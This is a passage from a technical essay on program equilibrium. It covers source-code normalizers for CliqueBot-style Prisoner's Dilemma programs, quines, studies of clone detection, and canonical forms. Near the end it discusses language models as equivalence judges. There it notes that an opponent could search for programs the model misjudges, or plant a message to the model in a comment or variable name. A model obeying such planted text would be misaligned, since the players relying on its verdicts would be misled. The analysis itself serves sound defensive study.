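L has fewer than 150 characters, so two copies of it cooperate. An opponent can submit a copy of L with a 1,000-character comment added. The padded copy has the same normal form as L, so L cooperates with it. But the padded copy's own text is too long, so it defects and gets 5, while L gets 0. The normalizer is correct to remove the comment, since doing so doesn't change the program as a function of `me` and `opp`. The exploit works because L, unlike B, doesn't always return C when its two inputs have the same normal form.

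A programmer might more naturally test the length of `opp`, to avoid running `norm` on an enormous file. An attacker gains nothing from this test, because a padded copy would cooperate with the short program, which would defect. But an honest programmer who writes long comments would get 0 instead of 3.

The safe rule is that a program should read `me` and `opp` only through `norm`. To prove that this is enough, write N for the normalizer and f(me, opp) for the move that a program p returns. Assume, as in the argument for B's equilibrium, that the normalizer's rules leave every program the same function of `me` and `opp`. If p follows the safe rule, its move depends only on the two normal forms, so there is a function g with f(me, opp) = g(N(me), N(opp)). Now let q be any program with the same normal form as p. Since q is also the function f, its move against an opponent r is

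f(q, r) = g(N(q), N(r)) = g(N(p), N(r)) = f(p, r),

which is p's move against r. For B, g returns C when its two inputs are equal and D otherwise. When q has B's normal form and faces B, both inputs are N(B), so q cooperates and (B, B) is an equilibrium. The proof fails for L because `len(me)` depends on more than N(me).

The rule is stricter than necessary. If L returned C instead of D for long texts, a padded copy would cooperate with L, and (L, L) would still be an equilibrium. But the padded copy would also cooperate with DefectBot, so its author would be worse off.

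A normalizer can enforce the rule by checking the syntax tree. If `me` or `opp` appears anywhere except directly inside a call to `norm`, the normalizer leaves the whole program unchanged, so it matches only exact copies of itself. The check must also catch other ways of reading the raw text, such as calling Python's `inspect.getsource` or opening the file on disk. The 2013 tournament banned all file access.

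No normalizer can make two different source texts interchangeable for every program that might read them. Two pieces of code are contextually equivalent if replacing one with the other never changes the result of any surrounding program. *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval* (DAY, 2012) cites Mitchell Wand's proof that, in a lambda calculus whose functions can receive their arguments as unevaluated code, two terms are contextually equivalent only if they are alpha-equivalent, meaning they differ at most in the names of their bound variables. In a program game, an opponent can distinguish even alpha-equivalent programs, because it receives the source text with its variable names.

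### Passing normal forms instead of texts

The platform could make the rule unnecessary by giving each program the two normal forms instead of the two texts. Plain CliqueBot would then behave like B. Even L would be safe, because its padded copy would receive the same `me` as L does.

If programs saw only each other's normal forms, they would have only partial information about their opponents. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study games with partial information in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their model, a program receives a probability distribution over its possible opponents, but a normal form narrows down the possibilities in much the same way. Suppose each player can always replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent and plays whichever move the player wants. They prove that the pure equilibria of the program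 game then have exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect.

Blind renaming replaces every name with one placeholder, so changing every `return C` (cooperate) to `return D` (defect) turns a program into a defector with the same normal form. A safe normalizer prevents a program B from being replaced by such a defector, because every program with the same normal form as B also cooperates with B.

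### B as a quine

If the platform passes only `opp`, B has to carry a copy of itself. This Python version, Q, does so:

```
def play(opp):
    s = 'def play(opp):\n    s = %r\n    me = s %% s\n    if norm(opp) == norm(me):\n        return C\n    else:\n        return D\n'
    me = s % s
    if norm(opp) == norm(me):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The string `s` contains the whole program Q, with `%r` in place of `s` itself. The expression `s % s` produces Q's exact text by replacing `%r` with a quoted copy of `s` and turning `%%` into a single `%`.

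Suppose another programmer renames the variable `me` to `own`, changing it in both the live code and the string so that the program still reproduces its own text exactly. A normalizer replaces the variable in the live code with a number but leaves the string unchanged because it is a literal. The two programs' strings still contain different names, so their normal forms differ and both programs defect.

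If a programmer renames the variable only in the live code, the result is no longer a quine, because it reconstructs Q's text instead of its own. But it contains the same string as Q, and its live code is alpha-equivalent to Q's, so the two programs have the same normal form and cooperate.

| Edit to Q | String literal | Text that the program reconstructs | Result against Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename in live code and string | changed | its own | both defect |
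| Rename in live code only | unchanged | Q's | both cooperate |

With exact comparison, the careless edit would leave the edited program open to exploitation. It would cooperate because Q's text matches the text it checks for, but Q would defect because the edited text doesn't match Q's own. With `norm`, a program's reconstruction of its own text only has to have the same normal form as the actual text.

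Programmers who write quines independently will usually write exact ones, either by hand or by generating the string automatically. The string then contains their layout, comments and variable names, and `norm` preserves them. If B and its seven variants were all exact quines, no two of the eight programs would match. The expected payoff would fall from the 2.19 achieved with tree rewriting to 1.25, the same as with no normalizer.

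Quines are immune to the padding attack. Even if Q includes the length test in both its live code and its string, padding the live code with comments doesn't change the text that the program reconstructs, so the padded copy still cooperates. Padding the string changes a literal, so the programs no longer match. More generally, a quine is a function of `opp` alone, and a normalization rule that preserves this function also preserves how the program plays, provided the program has no other way to read its text.

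### Three remedies for quoted code

`norm` could also normalize the code inside strings. It would have to identify which strings hold code and then parse them, but a line such as `s = %r` isn't valid Python and won't parse. Quoted code may itself contain quoted code, but each piece is shorter than the program around it, so the process ends.

A greater difficulty is that a program can also use its string as data. An honest quine might contain the line `if "o" + "wn" in s: return D`, which tests whether the string contains the word "own". The string's copy of this line splits the word in two, so the test fails and the line has no effect. If the normalizer also ignores variable names inside strings, an opponent can rename a variable in the string to `own`, which makes the program defect without changing its normal form. Normalizing a string is safe only if the program uses it solely to build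 an argument for `norm`.

Quoted code in Scheme is already a nested list, so a normalizer wouldn't need to parse it. But the moves in the 2013 tournament were also quoted symbols, written `'C` and `'D`. A normalizer that renamed symbols inside quotations would need to distinguish variable names from moves.

Authors could instead store the quoted copy in normal form. Each would run `norm` on the program, leaving the gap for the string, and paste in the result. Two authors who chose different names and layouts in their programs would then have the same string. This requires `norm` to be idempotent, which the equilibrium argument for B did not need. The program reconstructs a text that is already in normal form, so if `norm` changed it again, the program wouldn't match an exact copy of itself. `norm` must also accept its own output as input, including placeholders such as `%0`. Forgetting to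 normalize the string causes missed matches but not false ones, because `norm` still treats the string as an ordinary literal.

If programs get their source text from the platform, they don't need to store it in a string, so they can't differ in how they write that string. This is the best remedy where a platform can provide the text, as long as programs either follow the rule against reading raw text or receive only normal forms. Otherwise, storing the copy in normal form seems better than normalizing strings, because its failures are harmless.

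### Wrapped and obfuscated CliqueBots

Programs in the 2013 tournament received only their opponent's source. Before the deadline, a participant suggested also passing each program its own source, since quines seemed to add complexity for no benefit. AlexMennen, the organizer, was open to this until somebody objected that the two arrangements aren't equivalent. A program that receives its own source can check whether anyone has altered it, for example by verifying a cryptographic signature, but a quine can't easily detect alterations. L and its quine version differ in the same way. AlexMennen kept the original rule.

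The objector wanted to test the honesty of an opponent, X, by making two disguised versions of it, Y and Z. Each might consist of an encrypted block of text, a routine to decrypt it, and a call to `eval`. If Y and Z don't cooperate with each other, X probably recognizes itself by comparing source code, and the tester shouldn't trust it. The objector feared that programs with access to their own source would detect the disguise and change their behaviour during the test.

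Another participant replied with an automatic wrapper. In Python, it would look roughly like this:

```
def play(me, opp):
    return original(ORIGINAL_TEXT, opp)
```

The wrapper ignores its own text and passes the original program's text instead. A wrapped CliqueBot therefore plays exactly as CliqueBot would, and no code added to CliqueBot could detect the wrapper. The participant then noticed that one could detect it from outside by running the program with different values of `me` and seeing that they make no difference.

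Wrapping CliqueBot is a poor idea in an actual game. A wrapped copy cooperates with the original, but the original defects because the copy's text differs from its own. Two wrapped copies defect against each other, since each cooperates only with a program whose text matches the original.

Normalization doesn't change this. A wrapped B ignores `me`, so it isn't the same function of `me` and `opp` as B, and a normalizer with safe rules puts the two in different classes. As with FairBot, somebody could safely add the wrapped version to B's class by hand. If the copy is encrypted, `norm` would have to decrypt it before it could find B inside. B would therefore fail the honesty test, just as CliqueBot does. That seems fair if the tester's own program isn't in B's class, since B would defect against it.

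### When each author writes a normalizer

So far the platform has supplied `norm`. If it doesn't, authors must include their own normalizers in their programs, and the normalizers become part of the text that has to match. Two authors who each write a lexer, a parser and a set of rewrite rules will produce very different code, even if both normalizers are correct and would give B and V5 the same normal form. The comparison then fails because the normalizers differ, and both programs defect.

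Adding a normalizer can reduce the chance of a match. In the earlier example with 40 equally likely texts, plain CliqueBot had an expected payoff of 1.05. Suppose a normalizer merges all 40 texts but is itself made up of ten functions, and programmers write each function in one of two equally common ways that the normalizer can't merge. The programs then fall into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes, and the expected payoff drops to about 1.002.

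The failure is at least symmetric. Suppose program 1 contains a normalizer with safe rules, and program 2 matches program 1 under those rules. The two programs are then the same function of `me` and `opp`. Given its own text and program 1's, program 2 returns what program 1 would return for those inputs, which is C because the two texts have the same normal form. So either both programs cooperate or both defect. Two players who load different versions of a shared library, however, can end up with payoffs of 5 and 0.

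Normalization makes it harder to check that a program never reads raw text, because the normalizer has to read the raw text.

The most complete solution is for the platform to provide `norm` as a built-in function. Every program can then call `norm` without defining it, and both players get the same version. The platform has to provide only a little more than in Tennenholtz's original game, where the language already had a built-in test for whether two files were equal. The main drawback is that one faulty rule makes every player vulnerable at once. Players must also accept the platform's choice of which differences to ignore.

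Players whose programs run on separate computers could agree on a published standard instead. Each program should then name the version it uses, for example `load("norm", "2.1")`. Programs that name versions 2.1 and 2.2 contain different literals, so they defect against each other and each player gets 1. If both programs named only `norm`, one player could again get 5 and the other 0. Naming the version by a hash of the normalizer's code would be safer still, since two different normalizers could not then share a name. The computers must also run the normalizer identically, which can depend on the interpreter or compiler version.

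With a standard, players still have to coordinate, but they have much less to agree on. If 80 percent of them use one version and 20 percent another, and the normalizer removes every other difference, two randomly chosen players match with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which gives them an expected payoff of 2.36. Every new version splits the players again, and people who wrote their programs years apart are likely to name different versions. The publisher should therefore release new versions rarely, and mainly to correct false matches. Old programs that name the faulty version can still be exploited after the correction.

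### Self-reference in a Lean formalization

Duclaux and colleagues formalized much of the theory of program games in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and statements, and language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code.

Programs in this formalization are syntax trees, not text. Within a program's test, `.self` and `.opp` stand for the two players in the current match, so a program can refer to itself without being a quine. The formula `.eq p q` means that p is literally the program q.

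Duclaux and colleagues describe CliqueBot as a program that cooperates if its input is syntactically identical to its own code, but it isn't among the twelve programs whose matches they tabulate. In their notation, one could presumably write it like this:

```
.search k (.eq .opp .self)
  (.const Action.C)
  (.const Action.D)
```

This program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent is the same program as itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two of the tabulated programs use the same kind of test to check for a particular opponent. CupodTrollBot, for instance, cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects.

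These trees contain no layout and no names for the two players, so the formalization can't express the differences between B, V1 and V2. It does distinguish programs by their budget, k, because each program has a unique code number that depends on k. CupodTrollBot with budget k would therefore cooperate with a CupodBot whose budget was k + 1.

For some experiments, Duclaux and colleagues measure how similar two programs are by comparing their trees without the budgets. An equality test that ignored budgets would be unsafe. In their system a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, so a search limited to one symbol never succeeds. The CliqueBot above with k = 1 would therefore always defect, but the test would still match it with ordinary versions of itself.

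Quoted code caused difficulties in this formalization too. One of its theorems states that a program and the version with C and D exchanged throughout always play opposite moves against each other. The impostor X differs from B by this exchange. The proof also has to exchange C and D in statements about programs, but those statements refer to programs by code numbers, which the exchange leaves unchanged, just as renaming a variable in live code leaves a quoted copy unchanged.

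To get around this, Duclaux and colleagues assign the same number to each program and to its version with C and D exchanged. A program's name consists of this number and two symbols that specify which moves to fill in. Exchanging C and D in the name also exchanges them inside the quoted program.

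## Same behaviour from different algorithms

V6 plays exactly as B does, but neither the tree rules nor an optimizing compiler gives the two programs the same normal form. If `norm` returns text, V6 looks like this:

```
def play(me, opp):
    a = norm(opp)
    b = norm(me)
    if len(a) != len(b):
        return D
    for i in range(len(a)):
        if a[i] != b[i]:
            return D
    return C
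```

To turn V6 into B, a normalizer has to establish that the loop is equivalent to `==`. A person would prove this by induction. Each pass through the loop either returns D or extends the matching prefix of `a` and `b` by one character. If the loop finishes, all `len(a)` characters match, and since `a` and `b` have the same length, they are equal. A rewrite rule can't perform this induction, because it replaces one fixed pattern with another, while the loop runs once for each character in the opponent's normal form.

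A designer could add a rule for this loop, but every other way of writing the comparison would need its own rule. Another programmer might count the differences and check that there are none, start from the end of the text, or write a function that compares the first characters and then calls itself on the rest.

A small change to a loop can also change what the program does. If `range(len(a))` becomes `range(len(a) + 1)`, the program still returns D at the first difference, but when the normal forms are equal, it tries to read a character past the end and crashes. A rule that recognized such loops too loosely would put this program in B's class. Under the 2013 tournament's rules, the program would then get 3 and B would get 0.

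### How differently people solve the same task

People who write the same program independently commonly use different algorithms. In *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel (2010) had about 400 computer science undergraduates write the same Java function, which splits a string of email addresses into single addresses and separates the valid ones from the invalid ones. The students worked in teams of two or three, tutors kept the teams from copying each other, and every team had the same tests. Of the 156 solutions, 109 compiled and passed. The shortest had 8 statements and the longest 55.

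The researchers then ran two clone detectors on the solutions: ConQAT, which compares tokens, and Deckard, which compares syntax trees. They chose settings so lenient that the tools would have raised too many false alarms in practice. Deckard could process only 50 of the programs.

| Detector | Clone types | Pairs that share any clone | Pairs that match almost entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConQAT | 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
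| ConQAT | 1 and 2 | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| ConQAT | 1 to 3 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Deckard | 1 and 2 | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Deckard | 1 to 3 | 9.7% | 0.8% |

"Almost entirely" means that clones cover at least 90 percent of the statements. If two players submitted programs as varied as these, a normalizer that removed type 1 and type 2 differences would match them at most about one time in a thousand. The expected payoff would be about 1.002.

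Better tools would help only a little. Juergens and colleagues compared 55 randomly chosen pairs by hand and sorted the differences by whether any known method could remove them, at least in principle. The removable differences included different control statements, extra variables, reordered statements and unnecessary code. The others were different algorithms and data structures. Only 4 of the 55 pairs, about 7 percent, had only removable differences. Even a normalizer that combined every known method would therefore give an expected payoff of about 1.15.

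Much of the variation came from one small step, splitting the string. Some students called a library method that splits text at a regular expression, some used Java's older `StringTokenizer`, and others wrote their own loops. Juergens and colleagues print three of these loops. One student joined the valid addresses into a single string and later split it again, while others used a list.

Two programs can also pass the same tests and still compute different functions. Of the two solutions the paper prints in full, one passes the separator to the regular-expression method and makes an exception only for a backslash. If the separator were a vertical bar, which has a special meaning in regular expressions, this program would split the text into single characters, while the other would split it correctly. A normalizer that merged the two because both passed the tests would produce a false match.

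Wagner (2016), in *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different?*, repeated the comparison with more tasks and a second language. The study used 2,800 solutions to 14 problems from Google's 2014 Code Jam programming contest, with 100 Java and 100 C programs for each problem. The same two detectors found no pair of Java programs that matched as whole files. In C, the better detector matched 1.73 percent of pairs, though the study allowed matching files to differ in up to 16 lines, and the C programs averaged only 46 lines. Fewer than 16 percent of pairs had even a similar part that either tool could find.

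In a sample of 70 pairs that the detectors had missed, 86 percent differed in their algorithms, 79 percent in the libraries they used and 69 percent in their data structures. Some of these differences were slight. For example, Wagner counted a `switch` in place of nested `if` statements as a small difference in algorithm, and a normalizer could remove this difference. But in the Java pairs, the typical difference in algorithm was the largest the scale allowed.

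Wagner also tried CCCD, a detector made for type 4 clones. It runs C functions on partly symbolic inputs, which stand for many possible values at once, and compares the results. It found one clone among the contest solutions, although its developers had reported that it found 92 percent of the clones in earlier, smaller benchmarks.

### The trouble with BigCloneBench

Many papers report much better results for type 4 detection, often with machine learning. They tend to use BigCloneBench and report F1 scores above 0.9. F1 combines the share of real clones that a tool finds with the share of its reports that are right. Jens Krinke and Chaiyong Ragkhitwetsagul argue in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* that these scores are weak evidence that a tool can recognize programs that do the same thing.

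The problem lies in how the benchmark was built. People judged whether a single Java method contained some function, such as copying a file. A method counted even if copying a file was only a small part of what it did, and for 88 percent of the methods only one person made the decision. If two methods were judged to contain the same function, a program labelled them as clones. Copying files alone produced almost 4.8 million pairs. One of the methods uploads a file to a server, so the benchmark labels it a clone of every method that copies a file on a disk.

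A 2022 study by Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul had already raised doubts about the pairs for one function. For the follow-up, they had people examine 406 pairs from the part of BigCloneBench that covers type 4 and the weakest type 3 clones, about 95 percent of the benchmark. They estimate that 93.9 percent of the pairs in this part do not have the same main function. They also estimate that 128 of the 179 papers that used BigCloneBench have results that the wrong labels could affect. A tool that called every pair a clone would get an F1 score of 0.98 on the full benchmark, because so few pairs are labelled as different.

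The benchmark would label X a true clone of B, because by its standard any two programs that compare normal forms share a function. For a player, this false match is the most dangerous kind of labelling error. Nothing in such examples would train a detector to tell X from B.

### Short programs

B has 5 lines and 25 tokens. According to Svajlenko and Roy, clone detectors usually set a minimum fragment size of 6 to 15 lines or 30 to 100 tokens, because very short matches are often coincidences. In a program game, a coincidental match works as well as any other if both programs cooperate.

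Short programs also leave less room for variation. Suppose two programmers make each design decision the same way with probability 0.8, independently of the other decisions. With 3 decisions, their programs match 51 percent of the time and the expected payoff is 2.02. The chance of a match falls to 11 percent with 10 decisions and to about 0.1 percent with 30, close to the figure for the email task. The students' five-line power functions, which matched in 17 to 20 percent of pairs after merging, fit this pattern.

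Writing B also involves no real choice of algorithm, because the platform supplies `norm` and the language supplies `==`. A programmer has to go out of their way to write V6. Juergens and colleagues mention an earlier study of open-source systems that found similar code mainly where programmers had used the same libraries. A platform can use this effect by providing a ready-made function for each common task.

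None of these studies measures how alike programs would be if their authors wanted them to match. The students and contestants had no reason to choose the most obvious wording, but a player who submits B has one. But the students all worked from the same specification, function signature and tests, and players might have much less in common. The evidence is most worrying for programs with more complicated jobs than playing one Prisoner's Dilemma, because those are likely to involve several choices like the one between a tokenizer and a regular expression.

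### Languages in which every match is possible

Any normalizer for a general-purpose language will produce some false matches or miss some true ones. If it did neither, comparing normal forms would decide whether any two programs behave alike, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible. Missed matches are the safer error, because an opponent can create false matches on purpose and exploit them.

This limit doesn't apply to every language. In Tennenholtz's loop-free language, conditions can only test whether two programs, players' numbers or moves are equal or different. A program can't examine parts of another program's text or contain a copy of it to compare with. In a two-player game, the only facts that can affect a program's move are which player it belongs to and whether the two programs are the same.

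That leaves four possible situations, and a normalizer can work out a program's move in each. The resulting table is a canonical form, because two programs compute the same function exactly when their tables are equal. CliqueBot's table has "cooperate" for both players when the programs are the same and "defect" for both when they differ. V6 can't cause trouble, because this language can't express it.

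The language's equality test could then compare tables instead of texts. A normalizer builds each table by considering both possible answers to the test, without determining which is right, so this isn't circular. Tennenholtz's theorem about achievable payoffs also still holds, because its program uses only tests of this kind and a deviator who submits a different text with the same table plays the same moves.

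The tables get large as players are added. Three programs can be the same or different in five ways, so their table has 15 entries, but the table for ten players has more than a million. The ordered binary decision diagram, which Randal Bryant developed in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986), is a more compact canonical form. It treats each test as a variable that can be true or false.

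Here are two programs for a three-player game, in Tennenholtz's notation. Both cooperate only if all three players submit the same program, but they ask their questions in different orders:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN
    IF P2 = P3 THEN DO(1,0); ELSE DO(0,1);
ELSE DO(0,1);
```

```
IF P3 ≠ P2 THEN DO(0,1);
ELSE
    IF P2 = P1 THEN DO(1,0); ELSE DO(0,1);
```

The normalizer must first assign equivalent tests the same variable. Let a stand for `P1 = P2` and b for `P2 = P3`. The second program's `P2 = P1` is also a, and its `P3 ≠ P2` is the negation of b. If the normalizer gave these tests separate variables, it would miss the match.

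Next, it fixes an order, say a before b. The first program already asks the questions in this order. For the second, the normalizer works out what the program does for each answer to a:

```
a true:    if b: C  else: D
a false:   if b: D  else: D     which is just D
```

When a is false, both answers to b lead to D, so the normalizer deletes that question. Both programs now have the same diagram:

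```
if a:   if b: C  else: D
else:   D
```

In larger programs, the normalizer also merges identical parts of the diagram. Bryant proved that every function has exactly one fully reduced diagram for a given variable order. The programs therefore match if and only if they give the same move for every combination of answers.

Some combinations of test results can't occur, but the diagram doesn't account for this. A third programmer might test `P1 = P3` instead of `P2 = P3`. When P1 equals P2, the two tests give the same result, but the diagram treats them as unrelated and the match fails. The table avoids this because it lists only possible situations. Diagrams can also become very large if the tests are badly ordered. For example, a program might cooperate if both tests in any of ten pairs succeed. Its diagram has 22 nodes if the two tests of each pair are next to each other, but 2,048 if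 all the first tests come before all the second ones. An opponent could use this to make `norm` run out of time, so the platform should limit the diagram's size and let programs that exceed the limit match only exact copies.

Richer languages can also have canonical forms. In the simply typed lambda calculus, every function has a type that specifies what it accepts and returns. This rules out functions that apply to themselves, and every computation ends. Two terms are equal under the calculus's rules exactly when they have the same normal form, apart from the names of bound variables. Computing the normal form can take an enormous amount of time, even for short terms.

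Dexter Kozen's Kleene algebra with tests even allows loops. It treats tests and actions as symbols without meaning and considers only the sequences in which they can occur. A normalizer can turn such a program into a finite automaton and reduce it to the smallest equivalent one. This would match a loop with a version that has the first pass written out before the loop. It would not match V6 with B, because their equivalence depends on what `==` and `a[i]` mean.

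### Language models as judges

Someone who reads V6 and B can see that they do the same thing, and a language model might detect it too. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, so random guessing would have scored 50 percent. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, correctly judged 78.0 percent of all pairs and 84.2 percent of the pairs made up of Python solutions to the same contest problem. When the equivalent programs differed only in their variable names, the best score was 91.5 percent, although a simple normalizer can remove that difference without error.

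More recent results depend heavily on the kind of difference between the programs. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applied one to five automatic edits to short Python programs. Several of the edits also appear in B's variants: renaming a variable, adding an unused assignment and swapping the operands of a comparison. Others change what the program does, for instance by replacing `==` with `!=`, which would make B play like X. Qwen3-235B, the most accurate of five models, judged 99.69 percent of 4,500 pairs correctly, with 14 mistakes. Its accuracy fell to 85.73 percent without the instruction to reason step by step. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

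A model that was good at judging equivalence wasn't always good at identifying what had changed. Mistral-Small-24B judged equivalence correctly in 94.71 percent of cases, but when Saghatchian and colleagues gave it programs that behaved differently, it identified the kind of edit responsible only 54.44 percent of the time.

Independently written programs are harder, as they are for clone detectors. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, 2026) uses contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. Two solutions counted as equivalent if both passed all the contest's tests, and as different if one failed. When both solutions were in the same language, o4-mini recognized 80 to 84 percent of the equivalent pairs, but it also wrongly accepted 17 percent of the different pairs in C++, 11 percent in Java and 7 percent in Python. The same model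 had been right 97 percent of the time on a benchmark of automatic edits.

Accuracy is a poor guide for a player because it counts false acceptances and false rejections equally. In tests by Saghatchian and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano was right only 55.49 percent of the time, but it rejected 99.33 percent of the pairs that behaved differently. If B used it as a judge, B would miss most matches but rarely accept a program that behaves differently. Sun and colleagues found that Mistral-7B accepted every equivalent pair and almost every different one. It would also score about 50 percent on a balanced set, but B would accept nearly any program that behaves differently.

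Suppose B asked a model for a verdict instead of comparing normal forms, and the model always recognized exact copies. A program that always defects, and that the model accepts with probability r, earns 5r + (1 − r), or 1 + 4r. This is more than 3 if r is above one half, so the equilibrium fails once an opponent finds one such program that the model accepts more than half the time. Average error rates don't show how hard this would be, because an opponent can try thousands of programs on the model before submitting one. Li and colleagues found such a weakness with very little effort. After o3-mini correctly judged two graphics-card programs to be equivalent, they introduced a bug into one by removing a line that makes its parallel parts wait for each other. o3-mini still judged the programs equivalent, and did so again when they removed a different line of this kind. An opponent could also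 write a message to the model in a comment or a variable name.

Even an accurate judge would not be a normalizer, because it gives a verdict on a pair of programs instead of a normal form for each. Like a similarity threshold, it might accept B with V5 and V5 with V6, but reject B with V6. Its verdict on the same pair might also change. Sun and colleagues report that o4-mini's answers varied substantially from run to run under identical settings. If each player's program asked the model separately, and each answer to an honest pair was "equivalent" with probability 0.8, the two answers would differ 32 percent of the time. One honest player would then get 5 and the other 0. The platform could prevent this by asking the model once and using the answer for both programs.

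A model could instead rewrite each program without seeing the opponent's, and the platform could compare the results. If the platform then ran the rewritten programs in place of the originals, false matches would be impossible, but players would have to trust the model not to change what an honest program does.

It seems safer to ask for a proof that a simple program can check. Some of the pairs in *EquiBench* come from a tool that searches for faster versions of a program and formally verifies that they are equivalent. In one pair, a single processor instruction replaces a loop that counts the 1s in a binary number. A proof for V6 would need the induction over the length of the text, but a checker could verify each step, whether a person or a model had written it. V6's author could submit the proof with the program, and `norm` would return B's normal form if the proof was correct. This only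 helps an author who knows about B, and that author could usually have submitted B instead. FairBot avoids this problem because it looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so the opponent's algorithm doesn't have to resemble its own.
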